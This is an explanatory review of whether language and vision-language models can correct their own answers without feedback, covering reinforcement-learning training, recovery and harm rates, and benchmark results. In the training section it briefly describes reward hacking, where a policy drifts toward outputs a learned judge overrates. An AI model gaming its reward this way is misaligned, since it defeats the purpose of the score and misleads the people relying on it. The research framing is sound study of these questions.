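# Can Vision-Language Models Correct Their Own Answers Without Feedback, and Why Might They Learn to Repeat Them?

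## What does it mean for a model to correct itself without external feedback?

In research on language models, self-correction means having a model revise an answer it has already given. A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. A vision-language model (VLM) works the same way but also takes images as input. Given a question about a chart, photograph or geometry diagram, it writes an answer, often after several lines of step-by-step reasoning. The dependence on earlier text is a weakness because, as Ding and Zhang (2025) point out in *Sherlock*, one wrong step in a chain of reasoning often carries through to the final answer. For example, a model that misreads a bar in a chart may do all the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer.

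A second look might catch such an error with some extra computing time. Researchers have long disputed whether it does, partly because they have used "self-correction" for different procedures. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, called the strictest version "intrinsic self-correction" and asked why a model that can reach the right answer on a second try did not do so on the first.

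### Training, in brief

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good responses to example questions. Developers change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each next token of a response more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as a per-token update. A person or another model has to supply the responses.

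Reinforcement learning doesn't need such text. The model samples an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights so that high-reward outputs become more likely. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. One complete sampled output is called a rollout.

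The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two sources for the score. The first is a checked reward, which most papers call "verifiable". For some maths problems, a rule can compare the model's boxed final answer with the known solution, and for programming problems, a computer can run the code against test cases. The second is a learned reward, used for tasks with no known solution, such as writing a poem. Here the score comes from another model trained to judge answers. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the training data for such a judge typically consist of people's choices between pairs of responses. A learned reward only approximates what people want, and a policy under long training can drift towards outputs that the judge overrates. This is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. For this reason, DeepSeek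 did not use learned rewards for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A checked reward is less likely to score a wrong answer as right, but it too covers only what the rule measures.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, maximise

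expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how differently the policy and the reference model spread their probability over possible outputs. It is the average of log(policy probability ÷ reference probability) over outputs drawn from the policy. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the policy favours outputs that the reference would rarely produce. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. DeepSeek used a small weight of 0.001 for R1 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference need not be the original model.

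*DeepSeekMath* (2024) is the origin of a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the policy produces a group of rollouts, and each rollout gets an "advantage" that compares it with its neighbours:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, within a limit on how much any one update can push. For R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question. If 4 of them are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right rollout then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. *Reinforcement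 Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that learning depends on the spread of rewards within a group, however many of its rollouts were wrong. A successful correction therefore gets no reward if it never appears among the rollouts.

### What counts as outside help

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer with no outside information about whether that answer was right. Huang and colleagues exclude input from people, other models, and external tools or knowledge sources. For example, an interpreter's error message is external feedback because it is evidence about the particular program the model wrote. A search result that contradicts a claim and a teacher's remark that the units look odd are also external feedback. *SC-Captioner* (2025), a study of models that describe images, makes the same distinction between intrinsic and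 extrinsic correction.

The correct answer is the most powerful form of external feedback, and it can influence an experiment without being noticed. Huang and colleagues re-examined earlier work in which the experimenters used the correct label to decide when to stop revising. The model never saw the label, but if its first answer was right, the procedure ended there, so the model could not change it to a wrong one. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) class such designs as unrealistic because someone who already has the correct answer doesn't need to ask the model.

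A fixed instruction to revise does not count as external feedback. Kumar and colleagues follow the first answer with a prompt that begins "There might be an error in the solution above". Because the prompt is the same for right and wrong answers, it carries no information about whether a particular answer is right. (It may still push the model towards changing its answer, which is a separate problem.) A VLM can also use the image again when it revises, but this is not new information, because it is the same image. In Ding and Zhang's formal description, the input for the revision includes the original image and question, the model's first response and the added instruction.

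Kamoi and colleagues add the condition that the first answer should be the best the model can give with the same resources. If the first prompt describes the task badly and the revision prompt describes it well, the second answer will probably be better, but the improvement comes from the clearer instructions. Putting those instructions in the first prompt might have made the second pass unnecessary.

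A model can count as correcting itself without external feedback even if it was trained with an answer key. Kumar and colleagues train a model to correct itself using a checker that compares its responses with known solutions throughout training. They still call the setting intrinsic because the checker is absent at test time. This reasoning is sound because, although the key has shaped the weights, as all training data do, the model's input on a new question doesn't indicate whether its first answer was right.

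Papers differ in how they classify fine-tuned correction. Kamoi and colleagues count it as using external information, while the benchmark study *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) puts it in a separate category alongside "intrinsic" and "external" correction. Those classifications are useful for studying what a model can do from prompting alone. Kumar and colleagues' usage is more helpful for studying what training teaches a model to do with its own answers, because it depends on what the model receives when it revises. Kamoi and colleagues' concern still matters for fair comparison, because if training improves the revisions but not the first answers, the gap between them will overstate the benefit of self-correction.

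### A second turn, or a change of course within one output

In the simplest procedure, the model answers, a new message tells it to review its answer, and it responds again. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure for logic problems and word games. For harder reasoning questions, it adds a step in which the model writes a critique of its answer, then revises with the critique in view. The critique comes from the same model, so the procedure still uses no external feedback. One of the protocols in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) instead has the model give a verdict of KEEP or CHANGE in the second turn, and a rule applies that verdict.

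A model can also correct itself within a single output. While DeepSeek was training R1-Zero, an intermediate version stopped in the middle of an algebra problem, wrote "Wait, wait" and began to work through the equation again without being prompted. Researchers now treat words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" as markers of this behaviour, and some insert the marker themselves. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) appended "Wait" to outputs that contained an error and let the model continue. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu et al., 2026) instead trains a VLM to produce its own special marker token between two responses.

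Second-turn correction is easier to trigger and score than spontaneous correction within a single output. A prompt for a second turn works on demand and leaves two complete answers to compare. Without that prompt, a model may never write "Wait", or may write it at the third step of ten, before there is a first answer to grade. Ding and Zhang concentrated on second-turn correction because it gave them this control. Ding and colleagues kept the single output but had to fix the format first. When they only prompted for it, the text after the marker often continued or patched the text before it, so they fine-tuned the model until both parts contained a full solution. Results from one form may not hold for the other, even though both count as intrinsic.

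### Counting what revision does

When a model answers each question twice and both answers can be graded, there are four possible outcomes: right to right, right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, label these confident, unconfident, critical and stubborn. Despite these labels, counting the outcomes doesn't show why the model kept or changed an answer.

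Take an invented test of 100 questions, on which a model gets 70 right at first and then revises everything.

| | Second answer right | Second answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| First answer wrong | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The recovery rate, R, is the share of wrong first answers that revision corrects, here 9 of 30, or 30%. The harm rate, H, is the share of right first answers that revision makes wrong, here 7 of 70, or 10%. Accuracy therefore rises from 70% to 72%.

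The general formula follows from the same bookkeeping. Let p be first-answer accuracy. A share 1 − p of the questions starts out wrong, and revision repairs a fraction R of them, which adds (1 − p)R to accuracy. A share p starts out right, and revision spoils a fraction H of those, which takes away pH. The other two outcomes change nothing. So

net gain = (1 − p)R − pH.

Zhang gives the identity in this form. Yang and colleagues write the accuracy after revision as p(1 − H) + (1 − p)R, using different names for the two rates, and subtracting p gives the same identity. It follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any model on any test.

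Whether revision raises accuracy depends on first-answer accuracy, p, as well as on R and H. If R stayed at 30% and H at 10% but the model had got 80 of the 100 questions right at first, revision would repair 6 of the 20 wrong answers and spoil 8 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy would fall by 2 points. At these rates, revision raises accuracy only when p is below 75%, the break-even accuracy. In practice, R and H will probably shift as p rises, since the questions that a better model still gets wrong are likely to be harder.

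The formula also shows the problem with some test designs. If a test uses the true answer to stop revision whenever the first attempt is right, H is always zero and revision cannot lower accuracy. Tsui's test sets contain only answers with errors, which is reasonable for studying whether a model can repair a mistake, but they can measure only R.

A net gain of zero may mean that the model changed nothing, or that repairs and damage cancelled out. Even a complete table doesn't distinguish a model that repeats its mistake from one that swaps it for a different mistake, because both count as wrong to wrong. A model that always repeats its first answer must have R = 0 and H = 0, but proving repetition also requires comparing the answers themselves.

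Many papers report transitions as shares of all questions, which are not the same as R and H. In the invented test, those shares would be 9% and 7%, while R and H are 30% and 10%. The difference can be far larger. Stav and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 went from right to wrong on 8.5% of the multiple-choice questions they took from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-level test. Only 11% of its first answers were right, so H was about 77%. Accuracy still rose by 2.5 points because there were so few right answers to lose. Kumar and colleagues also report shares of all problems, and Zhang plots shares in one chart but gives true rates elsewhere. If a paper states first-answer accuracy, p, then R is the wrong-to-right share divided by 1 − p, and H is the right-to-wrong share divided by p.

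## Do text-only models improve when asked to reconsider?

Most experiments on intrinsic self-correction use models that read only text. When such a model reconsiders its answers, its accuracy often changes by no more than a percentage point or two, and falls about as often as it rises. Accuracy tends to rise more on problems whose answers are easy to check, and to fall more when the prompt pushes the model to change its answer. Early results seemed to contradict each other, partly because experimenters set up their tests so differently.

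### Answer keys, prompts and temperature

Huang and colleagues reran methods that others had reported as successful, but without the answer key. Their main benchmarks were GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life). Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds.

When the true answers were used to decide when to stop revising, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Without the true answers, two rounds of revision left it at 74.7% and 41.8%, and GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of the GSM8K problems. The CommonSenseQA gain with the true answers required very little skill. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed among the options it had not yet tried would correct half of its wrong answers in two attempts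 and reach about 88%.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was right. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it did switch, it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. CommonSenseQA's wrong options often look relevant to the question, which may be why asking the models to look for problems lowered accuracy so much there.

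Huang and colleagues also found that one reported gain from revision came from an incomplete first prompt. The task was to write text using a list of required concepts, and the original experimenters had put their fuller instructions in the feedback prompt. Revision raised their score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

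Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that the negative results came from the test conditions. They objected to the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Huang and colleagues had run GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at a temperature of 1, whereas at zero a model always picks the most probable token. They also objected to the wording, because an instruction to "find problems" with an answer implies that the answer has some.

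Liu and colleagues tested four models on six datasets at zero temperature with three sets of prompts. One set was Huang and colleagues' own. Another had the model check whether its answer was correct or incorrect. The neutral set avoided both words and had the model verify that it had given "the most appropriate answer". These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Model | First answer | After "find problems" | After "correct or incorrect" | After neutral prompt |
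|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4 | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |

Changing the prompt's wording moved Llama's revised accuracy by more than 12 points, but most of that difference came from avoiding a drop in accuracy. The neutral prompt raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points over the first answers. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 answered just one more question correctly out of 1,221.

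The argument that temperature is to blame is weaker. Huang and colleagues had also run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, and both still lost accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a higher temperature hurt GPT-3.5's revisions but hardly affected GPT-4's.

Liu and colleagues think revision works much as step-by-step reasoning does, by giving the model more text to build its final answer on. One of their comparisons supports this but makes revision look less useful. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA without reasoning first, a revision prompt designed to make it give reasons before a verdict raised its accuracy from 75.35% to 75.92%. Asking for reasoning in the first prompt also gave 75.92%, without any revision.

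The largest gains probably also reflect poor first answers. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but the 3-billion-parameter version scored 85.2% on its first answers.

### Twenty-nine models on three benchmarks

Zhang repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Besides GSM8K, the benchmarks were BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and Corr2Cause, which tests whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Not every model ran on every benchmark, so there are 82 pairings. Counting the rows of Zhang's full results gives this picture:

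| Benchmark | Pairings | Accuracy fell | No change | Accuracy rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 3 | 14 |

On BoolQ, the changes were under one point for 18 of the 28 models. The larger changes were mostly losses, with six models losing about 3 points or more and none gaining more than 1.7. One of the six, Devstral-2-123B, dropped from 91.4% to 30.5%, which is so low for yes/no questions that unreadable output may be part of the reason. In the records Zhang could check, the scoring program counted answers it couldn't read as wrong.

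Some of the gains on GSM8K are hard to interpret because the first answers were so poor. Qwen2.5-72B started at 40.9% in Zhang's results, but Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured 95.1% on the same benchmark for a model of the same name and size in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Zhang's prompts or output limits probably lowered many models' first scores, and a second attempt may have recovered some of the loss. This may explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0%, one of the largest in the study.

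Llama-3.1-8B achieved that rise by correcting 381 answers, but it also spoiled 44, or 19% of the answers it had got right. Llama-3.1-70B corrected the same share of its wrong answers on BoolQ, 35%, and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 points because it had started with many more right answers.

Zhang also tested wording directly by having eleven models revise the same first answers to BoolQ under five instructions, which ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under the neutral instruction. The forceful requests to switch added more spoiled answers than repaired ones. These results support Liu and colleagues' finding that neutral wording is safest, but not that it reliably improves accuracy. Even Zhang's neutral instruction favoured keeping the answer, since it told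 the model to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it.

A model could avoid some of this damage by revising only when revision is likely to help. Zhang used questions with known answers to train a small classifier, called a gate, that decides when to revise. The gate doesn't have access to the correct answer. It uses only signals from the model's first answer, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words and whether the answer was in the right format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it from 80.8% to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy by 27.6 points, but using the gate left it at the starting level.

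Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on questions separate from its training questions. Only two of the 82 pairings had paired records of individual answers to confirm them, and both show that the protocol can greatly affect a result.

In the first, Olmo-3-7B got 533 GSM8K problems right both before and after revision, and no answer changed between right and wrong. However, the scoring rule kept the first answer when an output contained no explicit verdict, as 432 outputs did, so a perfectly stable score can come from the rule as well as from the model. In the second, Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost four right answers overall, but about half of its first attempts had run out of tokens before the reasoning was finished.

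### Is a revised answer better than a fresh one?

If a model's second answer differs from its first, the model may have corrected something or may just have answered again from scratch. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, distinguished these possibilities by also having each model answer a second time without seeing its first answer. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and repeated each condition ten times.

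On MalAlgoQA, a set of 709 four-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, revision was statistically indistinguishable from a fresh attempt for four of the models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about the order of events, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained significantly, from 53.0% to 54.8%, although Tao and colleagues write that no model did.

All five models got worse at guessing a film review's star rating. Some of that loss came from the prompt, which attributed a rating to "another annotator", even when it was the model's own, and had the model agree or disagree with it. With a more neutral prompt, the models revised far less often and the loss shrank but didn't disappear. Human annotators who followed the same procedure improved on all three tasks, so there was room for improvement.

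Tao and colleagues argue that a model with no outside information cannot become less uncertain about the right answer, but this is too strong as a general principle. Step-by-step reasoning adds no outside information either, yet it often raises accuracy because working through a problem can bring out what the question already implies. A second pass could improve an answer in the same way.

Stav and colleagues found that text-only models improve on Boolean satisfiability problems when asked to reconsider. In these problems, the task is to find true/false values that make a logical formula true. Finding them can be very hard, but checking a proposed set is easy. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%. Across the five models they tested, revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average and rarely made a right answer wrong.

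They also had other language models rate how easy the answers were to check in each part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy improved more where the answers were rated easier to check, with a correlation of 0.65. The ratings may reflect those models' own preferences, but the pattern fits the results on logical formulas.

### More turns and newer models

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more rounds of revision improved responses. It gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, with up to five turns on each. A separate model, GPT-4.1, graded every response against a checklist of about ten items, and a response passed only if it satisfied all of them.

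DeepSeek-R1 passed 8.1% of the problems on its first turn and 7.9% on its fifth. After the first turn, its reasoning used 69.7% fewer tokens and far fewer phrases that signal self-checking. In one example, by the third turn it was mainly confirming that its earlier solution was consistent.

Between the first and second turns, 2.6% of R1's verdicts went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. These are probably percentages of checklist items, because too few whole responses passed for them to be percentages of responses. If so, the harm rate was about 6% and the recovery rate under 3%. R1 mostly repeated its first answers, and the few changes it made left them slightly worse overall.

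Stronger models did a little better. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1% over five turns, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3%. The largest gain among all 34 models was 2.6 points.

There are few results for newer models. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on MalAlgoQA, and revision lowered its accuracy from 84.2% to 83.1%. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4%. In Stav and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from 97% to 100% on logical formulas and by 1 to 1.5 points on BBEH.

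In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) challenged four models' answers to 200 reasoning and maths questions with "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!" Some models gave up correct answers and others kept them, and their initial accuracy did not fully explain the difference.

None of these studies measured intrinsic revision in the strongest models available in late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models do any better.

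### Finding an error and fixing it

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) lists three abilities a model needs to correct itself: detecting an error, locating it and producing a correct solution. Failure at any one of them can leave a wrong answer in place.

Tao and colleagues found that models can detect errors to some extent. On MalAlgoQA, the five models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, yet their accuracy barely changed. To see how this can happen, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 four-choice questions right, then changes 5% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. That is 4 answers of each kind. It loses all 4 right answers, but if it finds the right option for only a third of the wrong ones, it gains one or two. Its accuracy falls even though it was four times as likely to change a wrong answer.

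To study the repair separately, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its first answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct option. Even with this information, the models often failed to fix their wrong answers. A model that ruled out its first choice and guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%. GPT-4o repaired about a third, the rate expected from guessing, while Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B repaired only 17%. Accuracy still rose for every model, but much of the gain came from leaving right answers alone, which is easy for a model that has been told they are right.

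More detailed feedback helps a great deal. When Lee and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 which checklist items it had missed, its pass rate reached 91.4% by the fifth turn. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it was simply given the whole checklist. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix a problem but struggle to identify what needs fixing. That is partly right, but the checklists can also give the model information that the first prompt did not. Lee and colleagues wrote most of them from reference answers, so an item can reveal what a good response should contain.

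*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu et al., 2026) avoided most of this problem by using requirements the model had from the start, such as an exact word count or a list of words to include. After each draft, a program reported every remaining violation, for up to eight revisions. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, managed 17.4%, and failed runs often returned to an earlier draft word for word. Because the feedback was external, the results don't show whether these models can find their own mistakes. They do show that the strongest models almost always fix simple faults once a program has found them, and that weaker ones often can't.

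Silver and colleagues tested the opposite case, where the model could already solve the problem but had to notice an error without help. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. Another model then inserted an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. Nothing in the prompt hinted at a mistake. These are the percentages of GSM8K problems that each model solved:

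| Model | No inserted error | Error inserted in its own text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 |

All seven models recovered at least some of the time, including those without special training for long reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B used a wrong overtime rate that had been planted in its solution, then noticed that the problem gave a different one and recalculated. But the smaller models failed on most problems that they could normally solve, so their difficulty was in noticing the planted error or breaking away from it. As with Tsui's test sets, every case contained an error, so the results don't show how often models would change correct answers to wrong ones.

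Silver and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors may be unusually easy to catch. A changed number often contradicts the problem statement, and the model probably wouldn't have made that error itself. This may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 recovered so well here but gained nothing from five turns on RefineBench, although the RefineBench problems were also much harder. R1 already checks its reasoning as it writes, so the mistakes left in a finished answer are those it missed or couldn't fix. Asking it to reconsider gives it no new information to find or fix them.

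## Do vision-language models improve when asked to reconsider?

In most published tests, VLMs fixed few of their mistakes when they reviewed their answers. Small open-weight models usually lost accuracy when they revised, often by 5 points or more. The main exceptions are three commercial models that gained on reasoning benchmarks. In principle, a review could fix both misread images and bad reasoning about correctly read ones, because the image is still available on the second pass.

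### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), Liao, Mahmood and colleagues asked four models to name what was in a specified region of an image. They used 100 images from each of two collections of labelled scenes, ADE20k and COCO. After each first answer, they told the model to "carefully review and refine your answer".

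On ADE20k, which has 150 possible labels, all four models got worse. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 35.9% to 30.9%, and GPT-4V fell from 40.4% to 22.3%. Two more rounds of review left GPT-4V at 23.0%. On COCO, three of the four lost accuracy, while CogVLM, which started at only 14.8%, gained about a point.

Liao and colleagues also checked whether the three open-weight models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They counted a changed answer as a verdict that the first one was wrong. The verdicts of LLaVA-1.5 and ViP-LLaVA were correct 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. CogVLM's were correct 59.5% of the time, but 84% of its first answers were wrong, so changing every answer would have raised its score to 84%.

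They published F1 scores for the same verdicts. F1 combines the share of kept answers that were right with the share of right answers that the model kept. Together, the two measures give rough estimates of how often each model changed its right and wrong answers. LLaVA-1.5 seems to have changed about 30% of its wrong answers and 23% of its right ones, and CogVLM about 64% of both. A change of answer was therefore almost no evidence of an error. The text-only models that Tao and colleagues tested on maths questions did much better, changing wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones.

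Changing a wrong answer rarely helped either. The estimated recovery rate was only 3% to 5% for all three models, probably in part because they had so many labels to choose from. Even reliable feedback had a limited effect. When Liao and colleagues used the answer key to tell LLaVA-1.5 whether it was right, one round raised its accuracy to 45.4%, correcting a net total of about 15% of its errors. ViP-LLaVA reached only 75.0% accuracy when the prompt contained the correct label.

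Models did better when the check was narrower. Liao and colleagues cropped or marked the image to isolate the region, asked the same model whether its label fitted, and passed the yes-or-no verdict back to it. LLaVA-1.5 rose to 40.3% on ADE20k over five rounds, and GPT-4V gained 2 points on ADE20k and 4.5 on COCO over three. This was still intrinsic self-correction, so some of the damage from the open-ended review must have come from how that review was set up.

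### The wording of the request

He, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correction is More than Refinement*, tested four prompts for reconsidering an answer on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One prompt told the model to "find problems with your answer". The other three told it to go back to the image and look for missed details, check its understanding of the context, or find anything it had omitted or misinterpreted.

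Accuracy fell in 70 of the 72 combinations. The prompt about missed details reduced accuracy the least on average, but still by between 6 and 11 points for each model. The larger of the two gains was MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5's rise from 66.8% to 69.8% on SEEDBench, a general test of image understanding. After a second round of revision, its accuracy fell to 63.8%.

Some of the largest drops in accuracy may have little to do with judgement. When LLaVA-1.5 was asked whether it had understood the scene's context and purpose, its accuracy on MMStar fell from 32.2% to 18.6%, below the 25% or so expected from random guessing. The model may have answered that question without choosing an option again.

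An example from He and colleagues shows how a model can change a right answer to a wrong one. InternLM-XComposer-2 had to name the shape of an object that was the same colour as a large shiny one. It answered "cylinder", which was right only by luck, because it confused colour with shape and reasoned that the large object was also a cylinder. On review, it described the large object as a sphere and, by the same faulty reasoning, changed its answer to "sphere".

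Luck can also produce an apparent correction. The same model correctly raised its count of chairs in a picture from two to three but got their colours wrong. He and colleagues found other cases in which a model seemed to guess. In one, the model placed a teapot behind a woman when there was no teapot in the image. Any such guess counts as a repair in the recovery rate if the final answer is right.

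Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss*, tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training it to revise. They told the model that "there might be an error in the solution" and asked it to evaluate the solution and give a final answer. Accuracy fell on seven of eight benchmarks, and the average across all eight fell by 5.2 points. Accuracy dropped from 68.2% to 60.0% on MathVista, a set of maths questions about charts, diagrams and photographs, and from 83.9% to 71.9% on AI2D, which uses school science diagrams. It rose only on MathVision, a set of competition maths problems, from 25.1% to 25.9%.

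Wang and colleagues plotted how often revision corrected wrong answers and how often it made right ones wrong, but gave no numbers for the untrained model. That model's accuracy on AI2D fell 12 points from 83.9%, so its harm rate, the share of right answers it made wrong, must have been at least 14%. The rate was higher if the model also corrected some wrong answers.

The losses also tended to be larger where the first answers were better, as the net-gain formula predicts when a model's recovery and harm rates are similar on every test. If the rates were identical on all eight benchmarks, the best fit would be a recovery rate (R) of about 6% and a harm rate (H) of about 14%. Revision would then break even at a first-answer accuracy of about 29%, and only MathVision was below that. The rates surely varied, so this is a rough guide, but it explains why revision could help slightly on the hardest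 test while doing serious damage on the easiest.

### Models trained to reason at length

Training a model to write out its reasoning might make it better at checking that reasoning. Ding and Zhang tested this with three models built on the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision. They used a gentler prompt that asked for a clearer and more accurate response and let the model refine its answer or write a new one.

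After three rounds of revision, LLaVA-CoT's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 63.2 to 63.0, and Mulberry's fell from 63.9 to 63.8. Neither model's score changed by more than 1.3 points on any of the seven benchmarks scored in percent. Revision therefore does not always lower a small model's score by 5 points or more.

The third model, LlamaV-o1, fell from 63.4 to 48.2. Ding and Zhang attribute this to a format mismatch. LlamaV-o1 reasons over several turns, and the correction prompt added a turn that its training had not included. On MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, its score fell from 75.6% to 18.4%, which suggests that the drop came more from a breakdown in how it answered than from reconsidering the questions.

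Outside criticism didn't help much either. Ding and Zhang gave LLaVA-CoT and another reasoning model, VL-Rethinker, critiques written by two other VLMs. With both critics, the revised answers were about as accurate as the first ones, and sometimes less accurate. Critiques can be wrong, so they are a weaker kind of help than an answer key.

To study correction within a single output, Ding and Zhang had a text-only model introduce an error into one step in the first half of a VLM's reasoning. The VLM then continued from the altered text, and accuracy dropped to about 25%, roughly the level of guessing. They searched the continuations for signs of reconsidering, such as "wait" or "check".

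Overall, they report that fewer than 10% of samples contained such a sign and that only half of those ended in a right answer. The detailed MathVista results are more mixed. LLaVA-CoT used one of these words in 104 of 1,000 cases and got 27.9% of those right, which amounts to visible, successful correction in about 3% of all cases. VL-Rethinker used one in 94 cases and got 63.8% of those right, or about 6% of all cases.

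These percentages probably miss some corrections, because a model can return to the right path without writing "wait". Every case also contained a planted error, as in Silver and colleagues' tests, so the harm rate is unknown. VL-Rethinker's developers had given it limited training in reflection, so it is not a pure example of an untrained model.

Ding and colleagues report that VLMs rarely correct themselves effectively within one output when they are only prompted to do so. This is partly why the researchers built training examples of successful corrections.

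### Where refinement helps

*Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest gains. It compares several ways of using extra computation on a question without changing the model. In its version of self-refinement, the model criticises its answer and uses the criticism to rewrite it. The model repeats this until it judges that no further change is needed or reaches a fixed limit.

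The tests used MathVista and MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images. The fairest baseline is an ordinary step-by-step answer, because refinement also gives the model room to reason. Compared with that baseline, refinement raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy from 84.8% to 89.6% on MathVista and from 61.4% to 67.6% on MMMU. GPT-4o mini rose from 65.9% to 73.0% on MathVista, and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 36.7% to 42.9% on MMMU. All three open-weight models lost accuracy on both benchmarks.

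For the open-weight models, the measured benefit of refinement depends on the baseline. On MMMU, Mulberry scored 28.6% when it answered directly, 38.1% after refinement, and 39.0% with step-by-step reasoning alone. Mulberry improved because it reasoned before answering, and refinement added nothing to that gain.

Majority voting, in which the model answers several times independently and the most common answer is chosen, is another useful comparison because it also needs no outside information. Voting beat refinement for every open-weight model on both benchmarks. On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 79.6% by voting and 67.8% by refining. For the commercial models, refinement scored 4 to 5 points higher than voting.

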